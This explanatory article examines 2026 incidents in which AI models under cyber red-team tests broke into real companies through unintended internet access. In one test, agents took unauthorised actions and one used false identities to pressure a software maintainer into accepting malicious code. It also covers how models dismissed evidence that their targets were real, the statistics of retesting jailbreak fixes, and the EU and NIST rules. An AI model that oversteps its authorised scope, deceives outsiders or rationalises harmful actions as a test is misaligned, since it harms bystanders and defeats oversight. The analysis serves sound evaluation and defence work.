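Opus attacked the wrong company because Irregular had given its fictional target a name that matched a real web address. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that its model had made a similar mistake. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that one of Meta's models also compromised an outside organisation. According to Constantin, Google later confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May.

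Irregular describes all the public disclosures as one issue that came from a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its three incidents involved three different fictional scenarios. Both companies say an unintended internet connection was the common factor, but it is unclear how many things went wrong. The Record noted that Irregular's report didn't give a total number of incidents.

The six runs are about 1 in 23,500 of those Anthropic reviewed, and Irregular puts the frequency at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. These figures don't show how often the models would attack strangers in ordinary use. Anthropic had removed the classifiers and monitoring that accompany its public models, and says those safeguards would have blocked the attacks. On the other hand, in many of the runs the model may never have had any reason to look outside the simulation.

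The evaluators' prompt put no limits on where Claude could look for the hidden information, and Anthropic thinks that clearly listing which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The models also used the false statement about internet access to explain away evidence that their targets were real.

But a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that written limits can also fail. The instructions named the simulated networks that the AI agents could attack and several systems that they had to leave alone. The institute gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents went beyond the test, taking 19 unauthorised actions, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities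 to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and the investigators found no resulting harm.

The institute's instructions didn't explain what the agents could and could not do with the internet, and OpenAI says the institute sees this as a possible contributing cause. A human tester would hardly need a written rule against deceiving a stranger who had nothing to do with the exercise. Rules of engagement work for people partly because common sense and fear of the consequences restrain them where the rules are incomplete. An evaluator can't rely on an agent to show the same restraint, so the most important limits have to be technical, such as a network that connects only to approved addresses.

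Someone also has to check that those limits work. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the usual way of scoping a security test assumes the environment behaves as both parties expect. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew the connection was open, and the two victims Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the attacks. The institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers three days after its test began, and staff contained the activity about an hour later. Hacking tests are hard to monitor because nearly everything the agent does looks suspicious, and Irregular says the incidents usually occurred hundreds of steps into a run.

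Tighter limits also make a test less realistic. Irregular argues that internet access is sometimes essential because real attackers use it. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (1 October 2026) says that the institute could resume most of its work after tightening internet controls, adding real-time monitoring and reassessing how it designs tests. Cutting off internet access completely would be safer, but evaluators might then underestimate what the model could do for a criminal.

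A model's belief that it is being tested can distort the results even when the model stays within its limits. The usual worry is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use, so that the red team finds too little. In Anthropic's six runs, models mistook real systems for part of a test and behaved worse. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then dismissed the concern, partly because it took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as a sign that the environment was staged. Only one run ended with the model stopping because it had concluded that the target was real. Anthropic singled out these six runs because they went wrong, so they can't show how often models misjudge their situation or how much this changes the results of an ordinary red-team test. They do show that telling a model it is in a simulation can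 alter the behaviour the evaluator wants to measure.

### Retesting after a repair

After programmers fix a software flaw, the tester can usually repeat the attack to confirm that it no longer works. Retesting matters at least as much for AI. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that fixing an AI system can introduce new risks, and recommend repeatedly attacking and repairing the system instead of testing it once.

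A failed attack on a repaired model is weaker evidence than a failed attack on repaired software, because a model's outputs vary between runs. If a jailbreak still works 2% of the time after the repair, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82% chance (0.98^10) of seeing only failures, and may report that the repair worked. The tester would need about 150 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate is below 2%. The runaway attacks in Irregular's tests occurred in 1 in 10,000 runs, and it would take about 30,000 clean runs to show with the same confidence that the rate is below that.

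Even 150 failures would show only that the developer had dealt with that particular jailbreak. Many software flaws are isolated mistakes that a few lines of new code can fix, but a model trained to refuse one form of a request may still answer another. Sinha and colleagues note that more than a decade of research has done little to make image classifiers harder to fool. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will make it do so.

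Sinha and colleagues compare unfixable AI weaknesses to Spectre, a family of flaws in computer processors, and to the insecure system that directs traffic between networks on the internet. Nobody has been able to remove either problem completely, so engineers block known attacks, add layers of protection and try to make new attacks harder. Sinha and colleagues therefore suggest recording an unfixable AI weakness as a class, with each attack listed separately under it. The owner can then mark one attack as fixed without implying that the whole class is gone.

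A useful retest would repeat the original attack many times, then try new variations that the developer didn't see while fixing the flaw. The 12 defences that failed against adapted attacks show why the variations matter. The retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop a jailbreak by making the model refuse nearly everything.

A red team's result applies only to the version tested, and a developer may replace a model within months. Other developers may also repeat the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe a method of extracting a model's training data. Researchers reported it to OpenAI, which fixed the weakness, but Google later released models with the same one. Better sharing of reports might have prevented this, as it often does with ordinary software, so security's disclosure procedures seem to carry over to AI better than its confidence in repairs.

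### What rules and standards require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to carry out and document adversarial testing. Developers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions, such as when a developer has searched and found nobody qualified. It is less strict about what counts as passing, since developers set their own criteria for deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

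The US agency NIST includes red-team exercises in its general catalogue of security controls. Majumdar and colleagues quote its description of them as attempts to "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems". This description fits a test of a company's network, or of an AI agent connected to one, better than a test of whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice. It also doesn't specify how many attacks a system must withstand.

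NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published more specific guidance on 16 October 2026, after the summer's incidents. It contains ten voluntary practices for training and testing what the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies recommend having both people and AI systems attack an organisation's controls and monitoring, but using AI systems only where an action outside the agreed scope couldn't harm critical systems. The agencies also recommend limiting agents' network access to an approved list of addresses. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they advise organisations to expect agents to "frequently" find and exploit configuration mistakes.

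The guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that breaks the limits on an agent's task or on human oversight, when neither the operator nor an attacker told the agent to take it. Limits can be implicit, so an action can still count even if the evaluator forgot to forbid it. An action that results from a prompt injection doesn't count, because an attacker directed it. This distinction helps investigators, but an agent can do the same damage with or without an attacker, and blocking unapproved network connections would help in both cases.

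The agencies recommend but don't require independent external auditors and evaluators. Under their guidance, work can start or resume if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. So two companies could follow the same guidance, get the same red-team results and make opposite decisions. The EU's rules for testing banks are stricter about the process, but they don't set a pass mark either.
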